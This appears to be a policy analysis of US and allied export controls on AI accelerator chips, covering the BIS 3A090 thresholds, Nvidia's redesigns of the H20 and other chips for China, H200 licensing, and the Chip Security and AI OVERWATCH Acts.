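On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses regardless of link speed because their TPPs were above 4,800. BIS had planned to give exporters 30 days' notice, but the government applied the rule to Nvidia's main data center chips within a week.

Under the new rule, a data center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

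| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | At least 4,800 | Any |
| 3A090.a | At least 1,600 | At least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | At least 2,400 but below 4,800 | At least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | At least 1,600 | At least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided all four. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die the same size as the H100's:

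TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is too low for the first and third rows, and its density is too low for the second and fourth. Nvidia kept the TPP only 1.3 percent below 2,400, the level at which the chip would have needed a license. The chip would have reached that level at 150 trillion operations per second.

The density test explains why the H20 has a large die despite being slow. With a TPP of 2,368, any die of 740 mm² or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and fallen under the fourth row. The formula counts the whole die, including circuits that Nvidia has switched off. Each H20 therefore used as much advanced silicon as an H100 but had 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

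BIS no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100. Nvidia also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, which 3A090 didn't limit for processors. The 2023 rule therefore made the best legal chip much worse at training but not at generating text.

The RTX 4090D was a simpler redesign. Gaming cards fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800, and the RTX 4090's is 5,285. In December 2023, Nvidia launched a version for China with the same memory but 11 percent fewer processing cores, which put its TPP below the threshold, at about 4,708. Its density, about 7.7, would have put it in the strictest category if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centers.

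That same month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers against redesigning chips around the limits. If a new design still enabled AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the H20 until 16 months later.

In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, for over $12 billion. A million H20s have the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, so legal sales may have added about as much training power as smuggling did. The same million H20s have the combined memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million H100s.

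### The 2025 license demand for the H20

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of standalone high-bandwidth memory to China because fast processors need fast memory. The same reasoning applied to the H20, which has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia could sell that chip to China without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company it would need one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

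The license requirement restored a limit on links between chips and added one on memory, two features that the 2023 rule had not restricted. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement.

The government reversed course within about three months. According to Fortune (2025), it began issuing H20 licenses for approved Chinese buyers in July. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that no published regulation yet required the payment.

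The licenses led to few sales. A second Fortune article (2025) reported that Kress thought Nvidia might sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. H20 sales were about $50 million, according to a summary by VectorShift, which blames geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. That was less than 0.1 percent of the $57 billion in revenue that Kress announced on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

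Meanwhile, Nvidia had designed another chip around the bandwidth limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX 6000D's memory would run at 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s threshold set in April. Chinese companies showed little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

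### The AI Diffusion rule

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which changed where chips needed licenses more than which chips were covered. It extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. It limited many other countries to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Because the limits counted TPP instead of chips, companies couldn't get around them by buying more of the weaker controlled chips.

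The Trump administration withdrew its support for the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations in January 2026, but the government enforced it only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access revived part of the idea. It uses combined TPP to decide when a data center's Chinese customers trigger a license requirement. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

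### The January 2026 rule, the H200 and the MI325X

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licenses for such chips, but under the rule it reviews each application individually if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

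| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |

The MI325X had been on sale for more than a year, so AMD can't have designed it around this limit. BIS evidently chose a round number just above a chip it wanted to include. Both chips still far exceed the 3A090 thresholds and need licenses.

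Applicants have to provide nine certifications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they must confirm or show, among other things, that:

- the sales won't delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from American customers
- the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no prohibited user will get remote access to them
- the buyer screens its remote users, and the applicant has listed those connected to China, Russia and six other places
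- a buyer that rents out the chips won't pass on AI models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission
- the buyer has described its physical security

The applicant also reports the chip's specifications, including its peak power consumption, and explains any changes since launch. The American laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own sample, so an exporter can't prepare a few special chips for the test.

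The volume condition limits a chip model's sales to China to half of its American sales, so a chip made only for China, such as the H20, would have a limit of zero. Case-by-case review is also open only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit just under the thresholds wouldn't qualify.

For chips that Americans did buy, the volume condition is generous. IAPS expected the initial limit of 900,000 H200-equivalents to grow by about 150,000 a quarter and then level off as American customers moved to newer chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. This is about right for arithmetic, but the H200's memory is only 20 percent faster, so the H200 improves on the H20 much more for training than for generating text.

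Several of the certifications are hard to check. An American company might complain about a delayed order, but IAPS points out that foundries have no incentive to report how they allocate their capacity. It also argues that BIS has almost no leverage over chips once they are in China. A company that has already bought all the chips it needs has little reason to fear being refused future sales. Tang and Tran note that a buyer can also redirect chips after import or use a shell company to hide who benefits.

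The rule applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to an American laboratory before sending them to China. It pays a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States. IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip for 900,000 chips. It also warned that the arrangement might not survive a legal challenge. The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports, and in December 2026 Rep. Gregory Meeks accused the administration and Nvidia of trying to get around that ban (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

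### Licenses and shipments since January 2026

By May 2026, the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If he did, the staff would have had less time to check certifications that were already hard to verify.

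Few chips were exported at first. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's report on the same hearing, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

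Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, and as of August each had received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If all ten companies had the same allowance, they could buy a million chips in total, close to IAPS's estimate of the limit.

Beijing had become the main obstacle. It wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) also reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place because American export rules treat it as part of China. The January rule is stricter about a Chinese company's data centers abroad than about those at home, so BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a license to send the chips to the companies' data centers in Malaysia.

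By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

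These numbers are difficult to reconcile. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. It would buy 600,000 only if they cost $4,000 each. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain much of the difference if Kessler was right in July that exports to both places were tiny. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be much too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors, while the stockpile estimate comes from anonymous sources.

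### The RTX PRO 5500

Chinese companies are now ordering Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a professional workstation card from the weaker end of its range that they can buy under the current rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total orders from China exceed six million. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them, which would mean 300,000 to 600,000 cards.

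The card has 84 GB of memory and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). The RTX 5090's TPP is well above 4,800, so Nvidia must have slowed the new card's arithmetic in some way other than cutting cores. Stan reports that the buyers mainly want it to run finished models. Nvidia plans commercial deliveries from early 2027.

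Three internet companies probably don't need three million desktop workstations, so many of the cards will presumably end up in data centers. Stricter thresholds would apply if Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for that use. Assuming a TPP of 4,700 and a die the size of the RTX 5090's (about 750 mm²), the card would have a density of 6.3, which is high enough for the strictest category. The buyers' plans are therefore a better reason to restrict the card than its specifications.

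### Whether redesigned chips show that a rule failed

Whatever numerical limit a government sets, chipmakers will build the best chip they can still sell. This is legal, but the rule has failed if the redesigned chip can still do most of what the government wanted to prevent. The table shows how much of each original chip's performance Nvidia kept in the redesigned version.

| Redesigned chip | Original | Arithmetic kept | Fast links kept | Memory bandwidth kept |
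|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| H800 | H100 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| H20 | H100 | 15% | 100% | 119% |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | 89% | Neither card has any | 100% |

By this standard, the 2022 rule failed. It was meant to keep powerful training chips out of China, but the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the chip it replaced. BIS's mistake was to restrict only chips that exceeded both limits, which let Nvidia comply by changing only the less important feature.

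The 2023 rule was much better at limiting training, because a buyer needed about seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. It did little to slow text generation, and this gap mattered more as companies began to use more computing power to run their models. The RTX 4090D is a minor case, since BIS wanted to allow sales to gamers and the card has only 24 GB of memory.

Fixed export limits get stricter relative to the newest chips as chips improve, although Nvidia, according to Stan, calls the current restrictions "outdated". The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's TPP in 2023, but it has only 4 percent of the B300's. If BIS left the 2023 TPP limit unchanged, the gap in training power would keep growing. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, since the H20 still has half the bandwidth of a B200.

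The delays in restricting redesigned chips did more damage than the redesigns. BIS took 12 months to restrict the A800 and H800, and the government took 18 months from the 2023 rule to restrict the H20. By then, Chinese companies had bought large numbers of each chip, which they could keep. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released the model more than a year after the H800 came under export restrictions.

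BIS could have responded to the H20 sooner, because the chip's specifications, including faster memory than the H100's, were public within weeks of the October 2023 rule. BIS may have deliberately accepted the faster memory to let Nvidia keep some of its Chinese business, in which case the delay was a policy choice. Nvidia's supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran see little sign of this, since the H200 policy doesn't appear to be changing China's drive to replace American chips.

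They also find that the government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or influence the conditions under which it develops. If the aim is to slow the training of the most advanced models, the H20 was a reasonable compromise and the H200 is a large concession. If the aim is to cap China's total computing power, a limit on each chip could not be enough, because a company could legally buy a million H20s.

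## Legal methods for keeping a product category current

Nvidia's redesigned chips showed that companies can start designing around a numerical limit as soon as it is published, so officials and lawmakers have tried other ways to define which products the rules cover. For example, a limit can rise on set dates, or a law can cover any product that works like a listed chip. Most of these methods make the rules either less predictable for exporters or easier to avoid.

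### A test chip for 2028

A hypothetical chip makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose that in 2028 a company launches an accelerator for inference, which means running a finished AI model. It has four small logic dies in one package, each next to a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the company sells it on a card for desktop workstations. Its specifications are:

- **TPP:** 1,500
- **Logic area:** 4 × 95 = 380 mm²
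- **Performance density:** 1,500 / 380 ≈ 3.9
- **Memory bandwidth:** 8,000 GB/s, the same as a B200's
- **Approximated transistor count:** 380 mm² × 100 million per mm² = 38 billion

When running a model that fills 60 GB, the chip could generate up to 133 tokens a second for one user, compared with 56 for an H100. It would be poor at training, since a buyer would need more than ten of them to match one H100's arithmetic speed. It would also be slower than an H100 when answering many users at once. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to control such a chip, but they would want the law to let them decide.

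### Fixed numbers

The simplest method is to publish numerical limits and amend them when they no longer cover the intended chips, as BIS does with 3A090. Designers can check a planned chip against the limits before spending money on it, but they can also use the limits to design chips that fall just below them.

The 2028 chip falls outside 3A090 for two reasons. Its TPP is below 1,600, the lowest level at which the entry covers a data center processor, and because the company sells it for workstations, the entry would cover it only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. To cover the chip, BIS would have to add a memory test and change how it treats chips that aren't for data centers. The separate control on HBM wouldn't help because it doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor.

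The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can amend a category quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from most of the usual requirements for public comment. BIS can issue a final rule without proposing it first, but it still has to notice a new chip, work out what the chip can do and get other departments to agree.

### Numbers that rise on set dates

BIS scheduled increases to a transistor limit in its January 2025 rule for foundries. Foundries must presume that a chip made with an advanced process falls under the strictest part of 3A090 and is meant for data centers. They can overcome the presumption if the finished package has an approximated transistor count below 30 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

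The increases are meant to leave room for ordinary chips, which also gain transistors over time. Apple's M4, a tablet and laptop processor from 2024, has 28 billion. A limit that stayed at 30 billion would soon have affected many products that have little to do with AI data centers. The schedule let designers know in 2025 what the limit would be four years later, without BIS having to issue another rule.

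The schedule is hard to choose. Raising the limit from 30 to 40 billion transistors is a 33 percent increase over about four years, while Nvidia went from 80 billion transistors in the H100 to 208 billion in the B200 in about two. If ordinary chips grow faster than BIS expected, the limit will cover too many of them. If Chinese designers learn to do more with fewer transistors, the limit will be too high, and the next scheduled increase will make that worse.

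This rule would cover the 2028 chip if the foundry didn't know the designer. By the approximate formula, each die has only about 9.5 billion transistors, but the whole package has 38 billion. To stop customers from combining the dies elsewhere, BIS accepts a low count only if the foundry packages the chip outside China or an approved packaging company confirms the total.

The higher limits for later years wouldn't help the designer, because the chip uses HBM. If the designer replaced the HBM with ordinary memory, the chip's 38 billion transistors would exceed the 2027 limit but not the 2029 limit. The chip would also lose most of its bandwidth, and that bandwidth is the main reason to control it.

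But the presumption doesn't apply to designers that BIS has approved or authorized, so a well-known American company could have the same chip made without triggering it. The transistor limits therefore help against unfamiliar customers and front companies, but they don't keep 3A090 itself current.

### Letters to one company

BIS can also tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular product, customer or use. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to amend the public list of controlled products first.

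A letter to the chip's maker is usually the fastest method. The government restricted the A100 and H100 by letter about six weeks before BIS announced its first public thresholds, and used the method again for the H20 in 2025. BIS could write to the maker of the 2028 chip within weeks of its launch. The workstation label wouldn't matter, because the letter could name the product.

A rival could sell a nearly identical chip until BIS sent it a letter too, and it might not know about the first letter. Nvidia told investors about the H20 license requirement because it is a public company, but a private designer might not disclose a letter. Other exporters would then have no published rule to check, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether BIS was treating competitors alike.

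The recipient of a letter can also design around its limits. Nvidia planned the RTX 6000D to fit just under the memory limit in the H20 letter. A letter that listed only the H20 would have been even easier to avoid, because it would not have covered a new model with a new name.

Letters are therefore best as a temporary measure. BIS could use one to stop sales of an unexpected new product while it wrote a public rule that applied to all companies. A deadline of perhaps six months for that rule would keep the private restriction from becoming permanent.

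### Catch-alls in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act combines several methods in its definition of a "covered integrated circuit product", its term for the chips and computers that would need a security mechanism. The table shows three versions of that definition. Entries ending in .z cover products that meet the thresholds for AI chips or computers but belong to another category. For example, 5A002 covers certain products with encryption, and 5A002.z covers those that also meet the AI thresholds.

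| Version | Categories listed | Catch-all | Data center test |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z and 4A003.z | Products under successor or "substantially similar" ECCNs | None |
| July 2025 | Same as May | Same as May | Commerce may limit coverage to products marketed for AI data centers |
| June 2026 | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related .z entries | "Functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items | Commerce must limit coverage to products designed or marketed for data centers |

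The catch-all's coverage changed more than its wording suggests. The version in the May 2025 U.S. Senate bill applied to products under similar classification numbers. If BIS moved AI chips from 3A090 to a new entry, they would stay covered. But a new kind of chip that BIS hadn't put in any such entry would not be, however useful it was for AI.

The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives refers to similar items, a term that could cover a chip that does the same work as an H100 but falls below every threshold in 3A090. This is the most flexible part of the definition because Commerce could apply it to a design that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the law.

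Functional equivalence is also the hardest part to predict. The 2028 chip beats an H100 at generating text for one user, but it has less than a tenth of the H100's TPP. Exporters might disagree about whether the two are functionally equivalent, depending on which function they considered. The amendment doesn't specify how similar a product must be, or whether Commerce has to announce that a product is covered before a company can break the rule.

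A violation of the Chip Security Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. An honest mistake about an unclear definition probably wouldn't be willful, but a cautious company might still refuse harmless sales. Commerce could reduce this problem by publishing examples and answering companies' questions about particular products.

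### The duty to "routinely modify" the definition

Under the June 2026 text, Commerce "shall routinely modify" the definition to ensure that "only" products designed or marketed for data centers are subject to the act. This is a duty to narrow coverage, so Commerce couldn't use it to add a chip just because the chip had become important for AI.

The duty developed from a weaker provision in the July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, which authorized Commerce to modify the definition but didn't require it to. The definition in that draft also depended only on how a company marketed its product. The June amendment added design as a criterion, so a company couldn't take a data center chip outside the act just by marketing it differently.

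Products can also become covered if Commerce uses the catch-all or BIS changes the ECCNs. The definition cites 3A090 and the other entries without fixing a date, so any changes BIS makes to them would probably apply. If BIS added a memory bandwidth test to 3A090, data center chips that met the test would also need a security mechanism.

A drawback of this link is that adding a chip to 3A090 to require tracking would also subject it to license requirements. If BIS later decided that tracked chips were safe enough to sell without a license and removed them from 3A090, the tracking requirement might no longer apply to them. Commerce would then have to rely on the catch-all to keep them covered.

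The June amendment also excludes:

- products not designed or marketed for data centers
- microprocessors such as CPUs, unless they are GPUs or similar products
- network switch chips whose "dominant function" is routing traffic

The last two exclusions spare companies from tracking ordinary server parts, but their boundaries may become less clear. Some products already combine CPU and GPU circuits in one package. A future network chip might do some of the calculations that GPUs now do, and the term "dominant function" doesn't specify whether Commerce should judge such a chip by silicon area, electricity use or what customers buy it for.

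The amendment also has a drafting problem. The exclusions apply to a "covered integrated circuit", but the security requirement applies to a "covered integrated circuit product", and the amendment defines only the longer term. Commerce would probably treat the two as the same, since the exclusions would otherwise have little effect, but a company with a disputed product might still contest that reading.

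For the 2028 chip, the first exclusion probably matters most. Even if Commerce considered the chip functionally equivalent to an H100, the manufacturer would point out that the card is sold for workstations. BIS could widen 3A090 to require an export license for the card, but the Chip Security Act would still not require tracking unless Commerce could show that the company designed or marketed it for data centers.

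Commerce could look at a card's design for evidence of what it was made for. Very fast memory isn't enough on its own, because scientists also use it. Fast links to dozens of other cards, or cooling that works only in a server rack, would be stronger evidence. A large order from a cloud company would suggest how the buyer planned to use the cards, but the June text has no separate test for buyers' plans. This matters because Chinese internet companies have ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards.

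The defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee released in December 2026 may word the definition differently. If it omits the word "only", for example, the duty to modify might let Commerce add products as well as remove them. Exporters could also be affected if the catch-all no longer refers to similar items or the data center exclusion no longer depends on marketing.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act defines the chips it would bar

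The AI OVERWATCH Act, another part of the defense package, is meant to stop sales of the most powerful chips to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) had one category, covered integrated circuits, which would have included both the H200 and the B200. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, added a second category, restricted integrated circuits, for chips that BIS would have to keep out of China altogether.

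Rep. Brian Mast's June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives uses the same two categories. A chip is covered if it falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry, or if it is functionally equivalent or substantially similar to a product that does. It is also covered if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2
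- DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s

The last test would turn the 1,400 GB/s limit from Nvidia's H20 letter into public law. Exporting covered chips to China would require a license, and BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it.

A covered chip is also restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. These limits fall between the H200 and the B200. The density test would stop Nvidia from avoiding the ban by selling half a B200, which would have a TPP of 20,000 but the same density as the full chip, about 25.

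Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 face much lower limits and are restricted if they meet any of the first three tests in the list above. As under BIS's January 2026 rule, a company couldn't design a new chip just under the higher limits for older chips and sell it to China on the same terms as the H200. The table shows the result for several real and hypothetical chips.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Status under the June text |
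|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered |
| B200 | 40,000 | About 25 | Restricted |
| New data center chip from 2027 with the H200's specifications | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted |
| New data center chip from 2027 with the H20's specifications | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Neither, because it is a gaming card |

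The definition's cutoff date lets the government accommodate a few older chips without setting a high limit that designers could build new chips to meet. But two chips with the same performance can then face different rules, and an old chip stays eligible no matter how many a Chinese company buys. The date may also cause disputes about whether a revised version of an old chip counts as new.

The tests for restricted chips don't include memory bandwidth. If its maker openly sold the 2028 chip for data centers, the chip would be covered because of its memory and would need a license, but it would not be restricted, because its TPP is only 1,500. If its TPP were 1,600, its density would be about 4.2 and the ban would apply. With the workstation label, it would probably fall outside both categories, because the act excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers.

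### Named chips and generations

The AI OVERWATCH Act's June definitions don't mention Blackwell, although officials and journalists often call the act a ban on Blackwell chips. BIS's January 2026 rule names two chips, but only as examples.

A list of product names would be very clear and would rarely cover the wrong product, but it would also be the easiest method to evade. A ban on the "A100" would have missed the A800. A ban on the "Blackwell generation" would be a little broader, but Nvidia decides which chips belong to a generation and what to call the next one. A law passed in 2026 also couldn't name a chip released in 2028.

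Naming specific chips is more useful for permitting sales than for restricting them. If BIS allows sales of the H200 by name, a company can't design a new chip to qualify for the exception. The cutoff date in the AI OVERWATCH Act has much the same effect without a list of chips.

### Frozen numbers and the 18-month ban

Congress can also decide how long a definition lasts. The June amendment's ban on restricted chips has no expiry date, but BIS can't change the numbers in the definition until 24 months after the Commerce Department gives Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. The 2025 version set the wait at 18 months.

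After that, a change would be allowed only if it did not harm national security, Commerce consulted Congress and updated the strategy at least 30 days in advance, and a majority of an interagency export committee approved. These conditions make it hard for one department to weaken the ban, but they also make the ban hard to strengthen, since they apply to stricter limits as well as looser ones.

The June text sets no deadline for the strategy. BIS would have to refuse licenses even for covered chips, such as the H200, until 14 days after Commerce submitted the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell H200s would therefore have a reason to finish it quickly. If Commerce submitted it on 31 March 2027, BIS could not change the numbers until 31 March 2029, after the hypothetical chip had gone on sale.

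BIS would still have one way to respond sooner. The covered category includes everything under 3A090, apparently even chips added later, so BIS could make a data center chip covered at once by adding it there. It couldn't make a chip restricted this way, because that category has its own numerical thresholds. BIS also couldn't change how TPP is calculated for the act, which uses the formula in effect on 1 January 2026. Fixing the formula prevents BIS from quietly changing the ban by changing the calculation, but it could cause problems if designers start using a kind of calculation that the formula measures badly.

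The 18-month period appeared in the Senate's version of the defense bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July press release from the office of Senator Jim Banks, the act's Senate sponsor, says the act would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld in December that the negotiated bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

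Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the period as "at least" 18 months, and that wording could matter. If the ban expires after 18 months, BIS could consider license applications for Blackwell chips the next day. If 18 months is instead the minimum wait before BIS can change the definition, as in the 2025 version, the ban would continue until BIS acted.

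An expiry date protects companies from an outdated limit that nobody repeals. New chips face that risk under the June text, because its TPP limit of 4,800 is already only 8 percent of a B300's TPP. But an 18-month ban is short compared with the time it takes to design a chip. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the ban began that day, it would end around the middle of 2028. A company planning a chip for China could wait for the ban to end, and a Chinese buyer could postpone an order.

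A mandatory review would be a better way to deal with outdated limits. The law could require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish an assessment every year and either keep or change each limit. The controls would stay in force if the review was late.

### How the methods compare

The ratings below are judgments based on the texts and on how companies responded to earlier limits. "Overreach" means covering products that the government has little reason to control.

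| Method | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to redesign | Risk of overreach | Would it catch the 2028 chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Slow in practice | High | Low | Moderate | No, under the current 3A090 |
| Number that rises on set dates | Automatic, but only in one direction | High | Low to moderate | Moderate | Yes, if BIS hasn't approved the designer |
| Catch-all for similar items | Fast once Commerce applies it | Low | High | High | Perhaps, without the workstation label |
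| Data center test | Immediate | Moderate | Low for marketing, higher for design | Low | Only if the design points to data centers |
| Letter to one company | Very fast | Low | Moderate | Low for other companies | Yes, once BIS notices it |
| Named chip or generation | Slow | Very high | Very low | Very low | No |
| Expiry date | Automatic | High if Congress doesn't extend it | None | Lower, because controls end | No |

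Unlike the other methods, the data center test limits how many products a rule covers, and the expiry date limits how long the rule lasts. Neither can keep a rule current with new chips by itself. In both acts, the data center exclusion overrides the catch-all, so a designer who can sell a powerful chip as a workstation part has little reason to worry about whether it is "substantially similar" to an H100.

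One way to fix this is to borrow from the foundry rule, in which BIS presumes that certain chips are for data centers and lets companies overcome the presumption. Congress or BIS could apply the same kind of presumption to any processor whose memory bandwidth exceeds a published level, such as 3,000 GB/s, whatever its maker calls it. The 2028 chip would far exceed that level, while even the RTX 5090, at about 1,800 GB/s, would fall well below it.

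BIS would still need to add a bandwidth test to 3A090, because the presumption would settle only what the chip is for. Together, the two changes would cover the 2028 chip under a public rule that every designer could check in advance. They would also cover some workstations for engineering and weather research, whose makers would have to show that they weren't selling data center parts under another name. BIS could use letters for designs that the rule still missed, and the catch-all for close copies of chips already on the list.

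## Chip controls outside the United States

Other governments also control exports of AI chips. Several use TPP, the American measure, but with a different threshold, and they have adopted American changes up to two years late. The delay has limited consequences for Nvidia's chips, because American re-export rules still apply to them abroad. But customs officers in Rotterdam or Port Klang enforce local law, and without a local rule they may have no grounds to hold a shipment that violates American rules.

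### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many countries base their export control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Russia and nearly all EU countries, but not China, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Members adopt changes by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. An agreed entry has no legal force in a country until its government writes it into law.

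Russia has blocked some proposals in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. The EU's latest update does include changes that Wassenaar members agreed in 2025, but the members couldn't agree on controls for AI chips or quantum computers, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Governments that wanted those controls settled on similar wording and adopted it separately. The British and Finnish entries of 2024 match almost word for word, including the same worked example of a chip with two processors.

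Under EU law, the European Commission can add items to the common list only if they reflect commitments that member states have accepted in groups such as Wassenaar. In 2025 the Commission took the view that member states could accept a commitment even if the group as a whole had not. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says the new items lacked unanimous agreement in the groups but had the member states' endorsement. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first time the EU had added items without such agreement.

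Acting outside Wassenaar gets around Russia's veto, but a member that stays out of the side agreement has no commitment to follow it.

### The European and British thresholds

| Government | In force | What brings a chip under control |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | TPP of at least 6,000 and links of at least 600 GB/s |
| Finland | 2024 | Same as the United Kingdom |
| Japan | 28 May 2025 | High memory bandwidth |
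| European Union | 15 November 2025 | TPP of at least 6,000 |
| United Kingdom, revised | 16 December 2025 | Entry aligned with the EU's |

Britain's first entry, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, required a license to export a chip to any destination if it met both conditions. BIS had dropped a similar two-part test six months earlier, after Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall outside it. Britain's rule didn't cover the H800, although the chip's TPP is more than twice the British threshold. Finland's list, in Edilex's *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024), had the same gap.

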